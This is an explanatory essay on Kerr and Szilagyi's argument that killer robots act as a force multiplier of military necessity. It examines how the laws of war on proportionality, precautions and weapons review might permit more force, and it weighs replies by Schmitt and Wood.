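# Kerr and Szilagyi on killer robots as a force multiplier of military necessity

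## The paper and the laws of war it relies on

In *Asleep at the Switch* (2016), Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi argue that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated, would expand what armies regard as necessary in war. The laws of war tie the force an army may use to what it needs to achieve, so weapons that make more things look necessary will also make more force look lawful.

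The subtitle, *How Killer Robots Become a Force Multiplier of Military Necessity*, borrows a term from military planning. A force multiplier is a capability that makes a given force much more effective, as night-vision equipment does for a patrol. Kerr and Szilagyi apply the term to necessity itself. They argue that a disruptive technology changes what is possible, and so expands the range of "what can prospectively be perceived of as 'necessary'". The word "perceived" matters because what a commander believes an operation needs may differ from what the law would count as necessary. Lawyers were already debating that difference long before robots existed.

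The paper began as a talk at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics in Miami. The programme, the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists it on a military robotics panel on 22 April 2012, alongside papers on criminal responsibility for robots' war crimes and on the "dehumanization" of the laws of war. Its title was then *How Lethal Autonomous Robots Become a Force Multiplier of Military Necessity*. When it was published in 2016 as chapter 13 of Edward Elgar's *Robot Law*, "killer robots" had replaced "lethal autonomous robots" in the title. The phrase had entered public debate in the meantime. Seven months after the Miami panel, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published a report with "killer robots" in its subtitle, and in April 2013 it joined other groups in a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

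Kerr, who died in 2019, was a law professor at the University of Ottawa and one of three editors of *Robot Law*. Szilagyi is a legal scholar at the University of Manitoba. A bibliography by the LAWS & War Crimes Project (2019) also lists their companion article, "Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?" (2018). In the chapter, they aim to challenge the view that armies will inevitably adopt killer robots, and they doubt technological neutrality, the idea that the same rules are adequate for any technology.

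### Which weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many states share this definition. The weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of tank. The person who switched it on has not chosen the specific target and probably doesn't know when or where it will strike.

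This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do the guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and nearly always under the watch of an operator who can step in, though mines are a major exception.

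Kerr and Szilagyi write about something narrower and more futuristic, machines that "might one day target and kill people without human intervention or oversight". The difference is easy to miss. Reeves and Thurnher (2013), in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point*, used almost the same "once activated" wording as the ICRC but wrote that no fully autonomous weapon existed or had even reached the design stage. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as already part of present conflicts. Much of that disagreement is probably about whether mines and missile defences count as autonomous weapons.

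A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a person picks the target and gives the command to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies weapons by how much control a person has. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command; one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, but someone can override it; and one with a human "out of the loop" acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch sensibly treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the override has little effect.

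Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people to approve. The ICRC leaves them out of its definition of autonomous weapons because they don't attack anything themselves. Legally, a human still decides on each attack, but someone who quickly approves a long list of proposals may supervise about as little as the nominal operator who worries Human Rights Watch.

### One strike under three rules

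International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight, regardless of which side was right to go to war. The rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Suppose a commander is considering a missile strike on a lorry full of artillery shells, parked in a village street two doors from a bakery with a queue outside.

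Under the rule of distinction, which Kerr and Szilagyi call discrimination, the commander may direct the attack only at combatants or military objectives. The people in the queue are civilians, so nobody may target them except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Unlike a tank, which qualifies by its nature, an ordinary lorry qualifies by its use, so it is a lawful target while it carries shells and generally a civilian object again once it goes back to carrying flour.

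Proportionality concerns the people the commander is not aiming at. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to judge beforehand how many people in the queue the blast is likely to hurt, and how the loss of these shells is likely to affect the enemy's guns. The attack's lawfulness depends on what could be expected at that point, not on the harm it turns out to cause. The words "concrete and direct" exclude speculative gains, but the treaty doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. The ICRC notes that states have long argued about whether to measure the advantage of one strike or of the larger attack to which it belongs. The rule also applies beyond the parties to the treaty, since Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck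 find it established in customary law for both civil wars and wars between states.

Article 57 then requires precautions in attack. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the lorry really holds shells. The commander must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, which favours using a smaller warhead if it would do the job, or waiting if the lorry will soon be on an open road. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The commander should give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit one. If a school bus pulls up at the last minute and the expected harm becomes excessive, the commander must stop the attack.

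These duties apply even to a strike that passes the proportionality test. Suppose the commander expects two civilian deaths, which is not excessive given what the shells would do by evening. If waiting twenty minutes would let the queue disperse without any military disadvantage, firing now is still unlawful. The attacker must take feasible precautions and must not expect the harm to be excessive. According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting, incidental harm "can only be lawful if these two conditions are fulfilled".

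The commander could instead use an autonomous weapon that searches the district for lorries of this type. In the ICRC's view, the commander must then make all these judgements when activating the weapon, for every strike it could carry out across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That includes a strike on a lorry of the same shape with a fleeing family in the back. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, and it is arguing for a new treaty, so its reading is not neutral. But in practice, without human intervention after activation, nobody can check the street again before a strike.

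### Military necessity as licence and limit

The three rules above restrain an army. Military necessity both restrains and permits, and most of the trouble comes from this dual role.

The classic definition of military necessity is in the *Lieber Code*, the instructions, dated 24 April 1863, that the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army in the American Civil War. Article 14 confines military necessity to measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war".

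Article 15 then lists the many acts that necessity permits. An army may kill armed enemies, and also other people whose deaths are "incidentally unavoidable". It may destroy property, block roads and cut off the enemy's food. Under Article 16, necessity does not permit cruelty for its own sake or for revenge, torture to extract confessions, the use of poison, or the wanton devastation of a district. Necessity does not justify violence that does nothing to win the war, or useful violence that the law forbids.

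What counts as military necessity depends heavily on the second condition. Article 17 of the *Lieber Code* allowed an army to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to bring about a quicker surrender. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. Starvation could still end a siege, but states had changed the law, which narrowed what an army could lawfully call necessary. The first condition can change too, because what is indispensable depends partly on the means an army has, and this is the part of the definition that a new weapon could affect.

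In the late nineteenth century, a group of German jurists argued that the necessities of war override the rules of war. Under this doctrine, called *Kriegsraison*, an army could break a rule if that was the only way to escape extreme danger or reach its aim. Since the army judged its own danger, the rules did very little to restrain it when they mattered.

Courts rejected that position after 1945. In *The Hostages Trial*, an American military tribunal tried Wilhelm List and other senior German officers at Nuremberg from July 1947 to February 1948 over reprisal killings and wanton destruction in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. The judgment, as reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), describes defendants who regarded necessity as "a matter to be determined by them" and as a complete justification for their actions.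 The judges disagreed: "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules." They pointed out that the relevant articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a treaty on land warfare, contain no exception for necessity.

When states want a rule to have an exception for military necessity, they write it in. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, for example, lets a state defending its own territory against invasion destroy crops and waterworks on land it still controls, if "imperative military necessity" requires it. The proportionality rule has no such clause.

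This limits what Kerr and Szilagyi can plausibly claim. If a robot swarm's attack on a village breaks a specific rule, a general's sincere belief that the attack was necessary is no defence. Their thesis is much more plausible if they mean that necessity expands within the rules, where the rules leave room for a commander's judgement.

The number of such places is disputed. Reeves and Thurnher, two US Army lawyers, hold that necessity and its counterweight, the principle of humanity, are foundations of the whole law. In their view, states already balanced the two when they made the specific rules, so a soldier who follows those rules has no separate necessity test to pass. They were objecting to 2009 ICRC guidance that included a section on restraint in the use of force, even against people who are lawful targets. They read that section as in effect obliging soldiers to offer an enemy the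 chance to surrender before shooting. Many of the experts the ICRC had consulted withdrew their support over the section. If Reeves and Thurnher are right, an inflated sense of necessity can do damage only through the specific rules, for example by changing what counts as a military advantage or a feasible precaution. If the ICRC is right, it can also weaken necessity's separate role as a limit on force. Reeves and Thurnher want states to keep their freedom of action, and they fear that humanitarian concerns will displace necessity, which is the reverse of the danger Kerr and Szilagyi see.

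### Necessary and still unlawful

Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse because both sound like a demand not to use too much force. Necessity concerns whether an army needs a given use of force to defeat the enemy, while proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage.

The lorry shows that necessity and proportionality are separate tests. If its shells will supply an assault at dawn and a missile tonight is the only way to stop them, the strike is necessary in the ordinary sense. But if the driver has parked against a block of flats where two hundred people are asleep, the strike may well be disproportionate, and the lack of an alternative doesn't change that. If the lorry is instead empty and abandoned on a moor, of no further use to anyone, blowing it up would cause no civilian harm. But it would also bring no military advantage,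 so the lorry isn't a lawful target.

So even if autonomous weapons make more strikes seem necessary, they do not automatically make more civilian deaths lawful. For that to happen, the change in what seems necessary must also affect the proportionality test, most likely through the idea of military advantage. A commander who now thinks it essential to destroy every supply lorry will probably also put a higher value on destroying any particular one, and the higher that value, the more civilian harm can pass as not excessive. The treaty's requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" is an obstacle to this, but commanders are the first to apply it.

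## How new weapons are said to enlarge what counts as necessary

Kerr and Szilagyi's argument has roughly four steps:

1. Autonomous weapons make new kinds of military operation possible.
2. What is possible shapes what commanders and planners see as necessary.
3. IHL is technologically neutral, so it accepts the new capability as a given and applies its existing rules.
4. So more destructive force passes as necessary and proportionate.

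The list is a reconstruction, but its first two steps stay close to what Kerr and Szilagyi write about disruptive technology and perceived necessity. They also write that "technological neutrality is not a safe presumption". Using that remark to connect perceived necessity to the law is part of the reconstruction.

The wording closest to the fourth step comes from a newspaper editorial Kerr wrote alone, *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* (Kerr, 2014). He wrote that having killer robots available would multiply "perceived military needs". He expected this to end up "skewing the proportionality metric" and amplifying new forms of lethal force. Kerr's online archive dates the editorial to both 2014 and 2016, but the University of Ottawa (2014) dates it to 27 April 2014, the day before the campaign events it announces.

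### From a new ability to a new need

The first step is hard to dispute. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the maxim that "[t]echnology determines how wars can be fought". One of many recent examples is the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a tail kit that turns a free-fall bomb into a guided one. Schmitt, in *Targeting and Humanitarian Law*, puts its accuracy at about 20 feet, meaning half the bombs land within a circle of that radius. Each bomb can go to a different target, so even a single-seat fighter like the F-16 can hit several on one flight. The kit cost only about $21,000.

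Autonomous weapons would go further than remotely piloted drones. The number of trained operators limits how many drone attacks an army can make at once, and weapons that choose their own targets remove most of that limit. They can also keep attacking after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

The argument depends more on its second step, because being able to do something doesn't make it necessary. One link between ability and need is a commander's duty to the troops. In *The Next Drones*, Iacovelli (2012) describes the Miami panel at which Kerr and Szilagyi presented their paper alongside Richard O'Meara, a retired US brigadier general. Iacovelli reports O'Meara as saying that, as a soldier looking after his own side, he "doesn't want to fight fair". O'Meara explained that commanders will take any weapon that might shorten a war or reduce casualties, because they owe it to families to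 bring their sons and daughters home. Once a machine can do a dangerous job, a commander who sends soldiers instead has to justify that decision. Missions that the same commander would have rejected for risking too many soldiers' lives also become worth considering.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) predicts that after a series of successful operations, soldiers will probably trust these weapons too much and accept the computer's answer instead of looking for information themselves. If so, a strike could seem necessary partly because a machine selected it.

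New capabilities also give the other side new targets, because once an army relies on a capability, its enemy has a military need to attack it. Blank points out that if satellites let one state find enemy positions, jamming or disabling those satellites becomes a primary objective for an adversary able to do it.

People reason this way outside war too. In Canadian parliamentary testimony about police powers, recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness said that "[s]omething that was not necessary before may be necessary now" because of new technology. The witness offered this as common sense. Necessity in policing is a different legal test from necessity in war, but the example shows that officials can stretch the idea without intending to evade a rule.

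Still, an act can't come to count as necessary just because a weapon makes it possible. Nuclear-armed states have been able to destroy cities for decades, and none has treated doing so as necessary since 1945. The second step is much more convincing for a weapon that is cheap, effective and safe for the side using it. Advocates describe autonomous weapons that way, so the argument gets stronger as more of their promises come true.

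### The trouble with technological neutrality

Laws are usually better when they are neutral about technology. A ban on attacking civilians that mentioned only swords and muskets would have covered few of the weapons in use by 1914. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends the neutral approach for autonomous weapons, arguing that the principle of distinction regulates the use of weapons rather than the weapons themselves. On this view, the principle limits when, where and how an army may deploy an autonomous weapon, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

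International humanitarian law isn't entirely neutral between weapons, since states have banned some outright, including chemical weapons. But the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions are worded the same for every weapon. Kerr and Szilagyi's doubt about the law's neutrality makes most sense if they are asking whether the same wording gives civilians the same protection. If a new weapon raises the military advantage an attacker anticipates, the proportionality rule allows more civilian harm even though nobody has changed the rule.

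The legal review of new weapons has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could correctly conclude that an accurate autonomous weapon breaks no rule when soldiers use it properly, without having to consider whether owning ten thousand of them will change what the army considers necessary.

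A neutral rule can also become stricter as technology improves. In *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, Schmitt observes that lawyers interpret IHL as requiring more of an attacker as weapons become more precise. So the third step has to be that, for these weapons, the added permission outweighs the added duties, since neutral law doesn't always favour the attacker. That is a claim about how armies will behave as much as about law.

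### Whether anyone can still refuse

Many people who write about autonomous weapons assume that armies will adopt them. *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an article in a British air force journal, opens its introduction by quoting a prediction that "autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed". Nuno Sousa e Silva (2016), reviewing *Robot Law*, wrote that robots' military advantages lead to "the inevitability of 'killer robots'", a few lines before summarising a chapter that rejects the idea. Kerr and Szilagyi insist that adoption is "not fait accompli".

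Kerr and Szilagyi seem aware of how fast military technology changes. According to Iacovelli, they reminded readers in their 2012 paper how quickly "RoboWar" had moved from game consoles to a real theatre of war. He adds that in 2009 the US Air Force trained more pilots for remotely controlled aircraft than for fighters.

The claims that adoption is avoidable and that these weapons create their own pressure for use are consistent, because they concern different decisions. A government decides over several years whether to buy a weapon, and can debate it, delay it or negotiate with other states. A commander who already has the weapon may have only minutes to decide whether to use it, with soldiers under fire, and so may have little practical freedom to refuse.

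The pressure on commanders is a reason for governments to decide early. In Ottawa in 2014, Paul Hannon of the campaign group Mines Action Canada argued for stopping the weapons before anyone builds them, because stopping them afterwards is much harder (infonews.ca, *Keep autonomous killing machines off the battlefield, activist group says*).

A difficulty remains, because a weapon is possible before anyone adopts it. If possibility shapes perceived necessity, a general who reads about a rival's prototype may already think it necessary to have one. Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate and a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar point in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. She writes that "the creation of military necessity where none yet exists" is inevitable if the weapons reach the battlefield. The phrase closely resembles Kerr and Szilagyi's thesis,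 but she doesn't mention them, and she mostly means armies' supposed need to own the weapons, driven by defence contracts, the pursuit of military dominance and a new arms race. Kerr and Szilagyi also mean the need for a particular use of force once an army owns them.

An arms race would make adoption harder to avoid than Kerr and Szilagyi suggest. Their side does have a precedent for states giving up a useful weapon. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada* (2014), Hannon recalls Canada's leadership on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. Most states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they thought the threat from Russia required it, so states can also reverse a ban they have accepted when they think the weapon is necessary.

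### More precise strikes, more deaths

The conclusion could be true even if every strike is carried out more carefully. Suppose an army can manage ten strikes a month with its present weapons and expects each to kill two civilians. It then acquires autonomous weapons that halve the expected harm of each strike and make a hundred strikes a month feasible.

| | Strikes | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Expected total |
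|---|---|---|---|
| Present weapons | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Autonomous weapons, twice as many strikes | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Autonomous weapons, ten times as many strikes | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The same hundred strikes, at a tenth of the original harm | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

If an army halves the expected civilian deaths per strike from two to one but carries out 100 strikes instead of 10, expected deaths rise from 20 to 100. The army could still truthfully say that its strikes had become twice as safe for civilians. Total harm falls only if the harm per strike falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises. With ten times as many strikes, each would have to cause fewer than 0.2 expected deaths.

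All hundred strikes may still be lawful. The proportionality rule applies to each attack and sets no monthly limit, and one expected death might not be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying an artillery piece, for example. Some states would treat the strikes as parts of one larger attack, but that wouldn't necessarily make them unlawful, because the military advantages add up along with the deaths.

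The example leaves out the possibility that the ninety extra strikes would end the war sooner, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. It also assumes that the army uses all of its new capacity, which the second step of the argument is supposed to establish. The arithmetic shows only that precision doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

Both numbers can move together with guided bombs, because the same tail kit that makes a bomb more accurate also lets a fighter attack several targets in one flight. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, Andresen (2025) observes a related paradox. Military officials routinely call recent wars, such as the one against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, the most precise in history, yet thousands of civilians continue to die. This fits the example but doesn't confirm it, because Andresen explains the deaths differently. He argues that existing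 law was never designed for wars in which states rely heavily on air power and enemy fighters live among civilians.

### Three different ways to get more force

In the example, the army accepts no more civilian harm for any given target than before, but it attacks more targets. Kerr and Szilagyi's words clearly support this effect, since they argue from a change in what is possible.

An army might also value each target more highly. Suppose an enemy has forty supply lorries and the army can destroy only one a night. Losing one lorry barely affects the enemy's guns, so destroying it justifies very little civilian harm. With a swarm that could destroy all forty before morning, the commander may see each lorry as part of a plan to silence the guns, and may accept more harm to hit it. Some of that extra value could be real if the swarm works, but some could be wishful thinking about what it will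 achieve. Kerr's remark about skewing the proportionality metric fits this effect best, because he attributes the skew to inflated military needs, which bear on the advantage side of the comparison.

Finally, commanders might come to accept more civilian deaths for the same advantage. An army that would once have called off a strike on a lorry if it expected three deaths might come to accept three, and later five, without thinking the lorry any more important. Nothing Kerr and Szilagyi write clearly supports this. "Skewing the proportionality metric" could be read broadly enough to cover it, but Kerr attributes the skew to perceived needs, and a growing tolerance for deaths would need some other cause, such as habit or distance from the victims.

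These differences affect how the thesis can be tested. A jump in the number of strikes would be evidence that more attacks had become feasible, but it wouldn't show that commanders valued targets more highly or had lowered their standards. Showing either would require records of what commanders expected to gain from a strike and how many deaths they would accept for it.

### If the robots obey the law

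Kerr's 2014 editorial contains two other objections to killer robots that readers could easily confuse with the force-multiplier thesis.

One argument against killer robots is that they can't comply with international humanitarian law. Kerr says they would have to tell combatants from non-combatants in the moment of conflict, morally assess whether a use of force is proportional, and understand military operations well enough to decide whether force is necessary. He thought this was far beyond any robot of the time or the foreseeable future. That is largely a prediction about engineering, so better engineering could prove it wrong.

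A separate argument is that sending machines in place of soldiers makes it easier to go to war and so leads to more wars. Iacovelli reports that everyone on the 2012 panel agreed on a version of this for drones, which let politicians commit to military action with fewer ground troops. International humanitarian law doesn't regulate the decision to go to war. The force-multiplier thesis is about how much force an army uses once a war is under way. If both are right, there would be more wars and more force used in each.

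Kerr introduces the force-multiplier claim with the words "even if killer robots are compliant with IHL". A robot that follows the proportionality rule can presumably still skew proportionality because it can only apply the rule to a value of military advantage that somebody has given it. Suppose planners decide that destroying a lorry is worth up to three civilian lives. The robot may then apply that limit flawlessly, calling off every strike that is expected to kill four. But if the planners set the limit too high because the swarm has changed their idea of what the war requires, the robot will repeat their mistake in every attack.

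The thesis may even get stronger as robots get better at following the law. An army has legal and practical reasons to keep unreliable robots away from towns, but it can lawfully send reliable ones to many more places. An opponent can accept all this and still draw the opposite conclusion, as Wood does in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, which argues that robots' abilities make lethal force less necessary.

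### Regulating beyond IHL

Rules about how to use a weapon come late if the problem starts when an army acquires it. Kerr and Szilagyi therefore conclude that IHL may not be the best, or the only, way to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Sousa e Silva reports that they see a pressing need for an international agreement but have no strong opinion on how it should address the problems. Peter Asaro is more specific in the next chapter of the same book, where he argues for laws that pre-empt autonomous weapons.

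Kerr asked for more concrete steps in the 2014 editorial, which he wrote alone. He called on Canada to create a national moratorium on the use of killer robots, strengthen IHL if necessary, be as open as possible about how it reviews and tests robot weapons, and take part in the international debate. A moratorium on use is an odd fit with his own argument, because it would let an army build and store the weapons, so they would be available when a commander felt the greatest need for them. His closing plea not to build them "just because we can" fits his argument better, as does Mines Action Canada's petition at the time for an immediate prohibition on developing and deploying them in Canada.

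By the following summer, Kerr was arguing for a ban in *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (2015), which discussed a recent open letter against autonomous weapons. He later helped write another, *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*, with Bengio and colleagues. It urged the government to join the call for an international ban on weapons that remove "meaningful human control" over lethal force, and more than 200 Canadian researchers supported it. Such a ban would probably still allow a ship's missile-defence gun with an attentive operator, but it would prohibit unsupervised swarms.

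## Whether better weapons loosen or tighten the rules

Several lawyers and philosophers have defended views that conflict with Kerr and Szilagyi's. These writers discuss autonomous weapons in general rather than Kerr and Szilagyi's chapter, so any reply on the pair's behalf is a reconstruction.

### What a weapons review leaves out

Kerr and Szilagyi's argument holds only if the law takes each new capability as given. But states screen weapons before armies use them and have banned some entirely.

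Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, relied on this screening in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), his response to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. He separates rules that outlaw a weapon from rules about its use. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a civilian with it is unlawful. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. The missiles themselves were lawful because Iraq could also aim them at troops in open desert.

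A weapon is unlawful in itself if it by nature causes combatants unnecessary suffering, nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or nobody can control its effects. Schmitt expects very few autonomous weapons to fail these tests. In his view, even one that can't tell a civilian from a soldier passes if the army can confine it to places without civilians.

His account of legal reviews supports Kerr and Szilagyi's argument more than it weakens it. He explains that an Article 36 review generally leaves out proportionality and precautions because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. An inflated sense of necessity would cause most of its harm through those two rules.

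A defender of the law could answer that Article 36 also covers any new "method of warfare", meaning tactics. Schmitt's example is a siege in which several autonomous weapons attack every vehicle entering or leaving a town. A state that has joined the Protocol must review that plan as well as the weapons. This requirement is a check on swarms, but lawyers disagree about whether it binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The review also covers only whether the law forbids the tactic, not how often the army will want to use it.

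Outright bans are a stronger check, but states rarely agree to one before a weapon is in service. Schmitt knows of only one modern case, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. He adds that the ban had little effect on what armies could do, because lasers that blind temporarily can usually do the same job. States gave up a weapon they didn't think they needed, so the ban offers little reassurance if autonomous weapons change what they think they need.

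### Reasonable mistakes about necessity

A commander's belief that an attack is necessary doesn't make it lawful, as the judges told Wilhelm List and his fellow defendants at Nuremberg. Wood applies this point to governments in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, arguing that a state may not deploy a more injurious weapon just because it believes the weapon will help it win. If that is right, perceived necessity can grow without changing legal necessity.

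The Nuremberg judgment also contains the best precedent for the other side. One of List's co-defendants, Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated in late 1944, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Hague Regulations let an army destroy enemy property when the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The judges accepted that the destruction may have been unnecessary in hindsight, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because of how the situation had looked to him. They convicted him on other charges. Lawyers now speak of the Rendulic Rule. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes it as judging commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided.

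Perceived necessity could therefore determine whether an act complied with a rule, though it couldn't excuse breaking one. The proportionality rule also leaves room for judgment, because the commander has to estimate the military advantage. Schmitt notes that destroying a command post brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and that a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. He quotes the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment".

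Schmitt also describes how programmers might build such judgements into a weapon. They could set a limit on civilian harm for attacking a single tank and let the weapon raise it when it finds a group of tanks, which poses a greater threat. He wants the initial limit to be very conservative and says operators must be able to adjust it as the war changes. This seems sensible, but planners who overestimate what the war requires could still set the limit too high. If many commanders raise it, their practice will probably influence what lawyers regard as reasonable.

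Even the principle of distinction leaves some room for judgments of military value. Schmitt says that when it is unclear whether somebody is a civilian, how much doubt an attacker may tolerate depends partly on the target's military value, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the chance of another opportunity. A commander who overrates the target may therefore accept more doubt. But sending a machine removes much of the danger to soldiers, which should make the commander accept less.

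This reply has limits. A reasonable commander can misjudge how much a lorry full of shells matters, but can't reasonably treat a bakery as an ammunition depot just because the army has acquired a weapon that could hit it.

### When a better weapon becomes compulsory

The duty to take precautions is the most direct challenge to Kerr and Szilagyi's conclusion. An attacker must choose the feasible means likely to cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. Schmitt infers that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. Standards also rise over time. He thinks lawyers today would call many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War indiscriminate.

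*Bombs, Bots* gives an example in which the law requires the autonomous weapon. An enemy command centre in a city stands next to an office building and usually has five to ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. The target is important enough for proportionality to allow up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The paper concludes that bombing the building would be illegal even though the commander knows about these errors, because the drone would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

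Suppose the bomb would kill ten civilians at the command centre and the drone would kill four, so using the drone saves six lives there. But suppose the enemy also has two minor posts with just as many civilians inside, each important enough to justify no more than five deaths. An army with drones may attack both posts, which an army with only bombs must leave alone. If it attacks all three buildings, it can expect to kill twelve civilians, compared with ten for an army that could bomb only the command centre. Every attack satisfies both precautions and proportionality, and nobody has exaggerated the value of a target.

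The better weapon has tightened the rules for attacking one building and made it lawful to attack two others. The duty of precaution mostly concerns how to attack, and a commander who has less harmful means can lawfully pursue more objectives. This supports Kerr and Szilagyi's conclusion better than an argument that depends on commanders deceiving themselves, although destroying the two posts might also shorten the war.

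The duty is also flexible, because it covers only "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on military considerations. In another of Schmitt's examples, a surveillance drone could help confirm where enemy forces are before an autonomous weapon goes in, but the army needn't send the drone if it has more valuable military work elsewhere. An army that sees more urgent tasks everywhere will find fewer precautions feasible in any one place. *Bombs, Bots* similarly accepts that an army may sometimes use a very limited autonomous weapon, despite the risks, when failure could lead to strategic calamity. A commander who sees potential calamity more often will find more occasions to use such weapons.

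The history of air war is the best evidence that the rules tighten in practice, at least for liberal democracies. American bombers killed more than 80,000 people in Tokyo, mostly civilians, on the night of 9–10 March 1945. NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 killed about 500 civilians, and many lawyers called even that disproportionate. Between 1945 and 1999, states agreed the 1977 Protocol, weapons became far more accurate, and the public in these countries became less willing to accept civilian deaths. These changes reinforced one another, since accurate weapons made it practical to demand more care, and that demand gave armies a reason to buy such weapons.

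Military procedure changed too. American forces estimate the civilian harm a planned strike would cause, and a higher estimate requires approval from a more senior officer. In 2013 the Obama administration went further than the law required for strikes outside active war zones. Except in extraordinary circumstances, it required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.

Kerr and Szilagyi would have to concede a good deal here, since these armies used much less destructive power even as the amount available to them grew enormously. But the wars of 1945 and 1999 are only loosely comparable. The United States was fighting a total war in 1945, while no NATO country was in danger in 1999, so the smaller death toll may partly reflect a smaller perceived need. Much of the later restraint was also policy, which a government can withdraw without breaking the law. And drones may have encouraged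 governments to strike where they wouldn't have risked a pilot.

### Robots that have no need to kill

Wood (2020) agrees with Kerr and Szilagyi that new abilities change what is necessary, but draws the opposite conclusion. A soldier may have to shoot quickly because hesitating could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and find out whether a young man is fighting or only cleaning a gun. If it also aims better than a person, it can put an enemy out of action with a shot to the knee, so killing him would serve no purpose. Wood argues that a robot designed to kill would probably violate Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which bans weapons of a nature to cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

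Kerr and Szilagyi disagree with Wood about what happens when an army gains a new option. Wood keeps the objective fixed, for example stopping a particular group of fighters, so a gentler way of achieving it makes the harsher way unnecessary. Kerr and Szilagyi argue that the new option also changes the objectives, because armies come to see newly possible actions as necessary. Both could be right about the same war if each fight became less deadly but there were more of them. They conflict directly over a robot that could wound an enemy but kills instead. Wood would call that killing unnecessary, whereas the expanding sense of necessity that Kerr and Szilagyi describe would tend to make it look justified.

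Schmitt's reading of the ban on unnecessary suffering exposes a weak point in Wood's legal argument. Schmitt reads the ban as a rule about what a weapon does to the body, regardless of what selects the target, and an ordinary bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a robot fires it. Wood's best answer is that robots aiming at vital organs would probably kill a much higher share of the people they hit than soldiers do. He cites a 1997 ICRC project that proposed treating a weapon as unlawful if more than 25% of its victims died on the battlefield, but states never adopted that threshold.

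He also concedes that necessity is no objection to lethal robots if killing brings a real military advantage that wounding doesn't. He would require the state to prove that advantage in its Article 36 review before deploying them. This would be a good safeguard against inflated claims of necessity, because a general's belief in the advantage wouldn't count as evidence. But the reviews Schmitt describes don't require this much proof.

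Wood would let a robot use lethal force when it asks a human for permission, and suggests the human could give blanket permission in advance. An army that thought killing necessary could give that permission at the start of every mission. His argument also mostly protects enemy fighters, while Kerr's worry about proportionality concerns civilians.

### Whether obeying the law is enough

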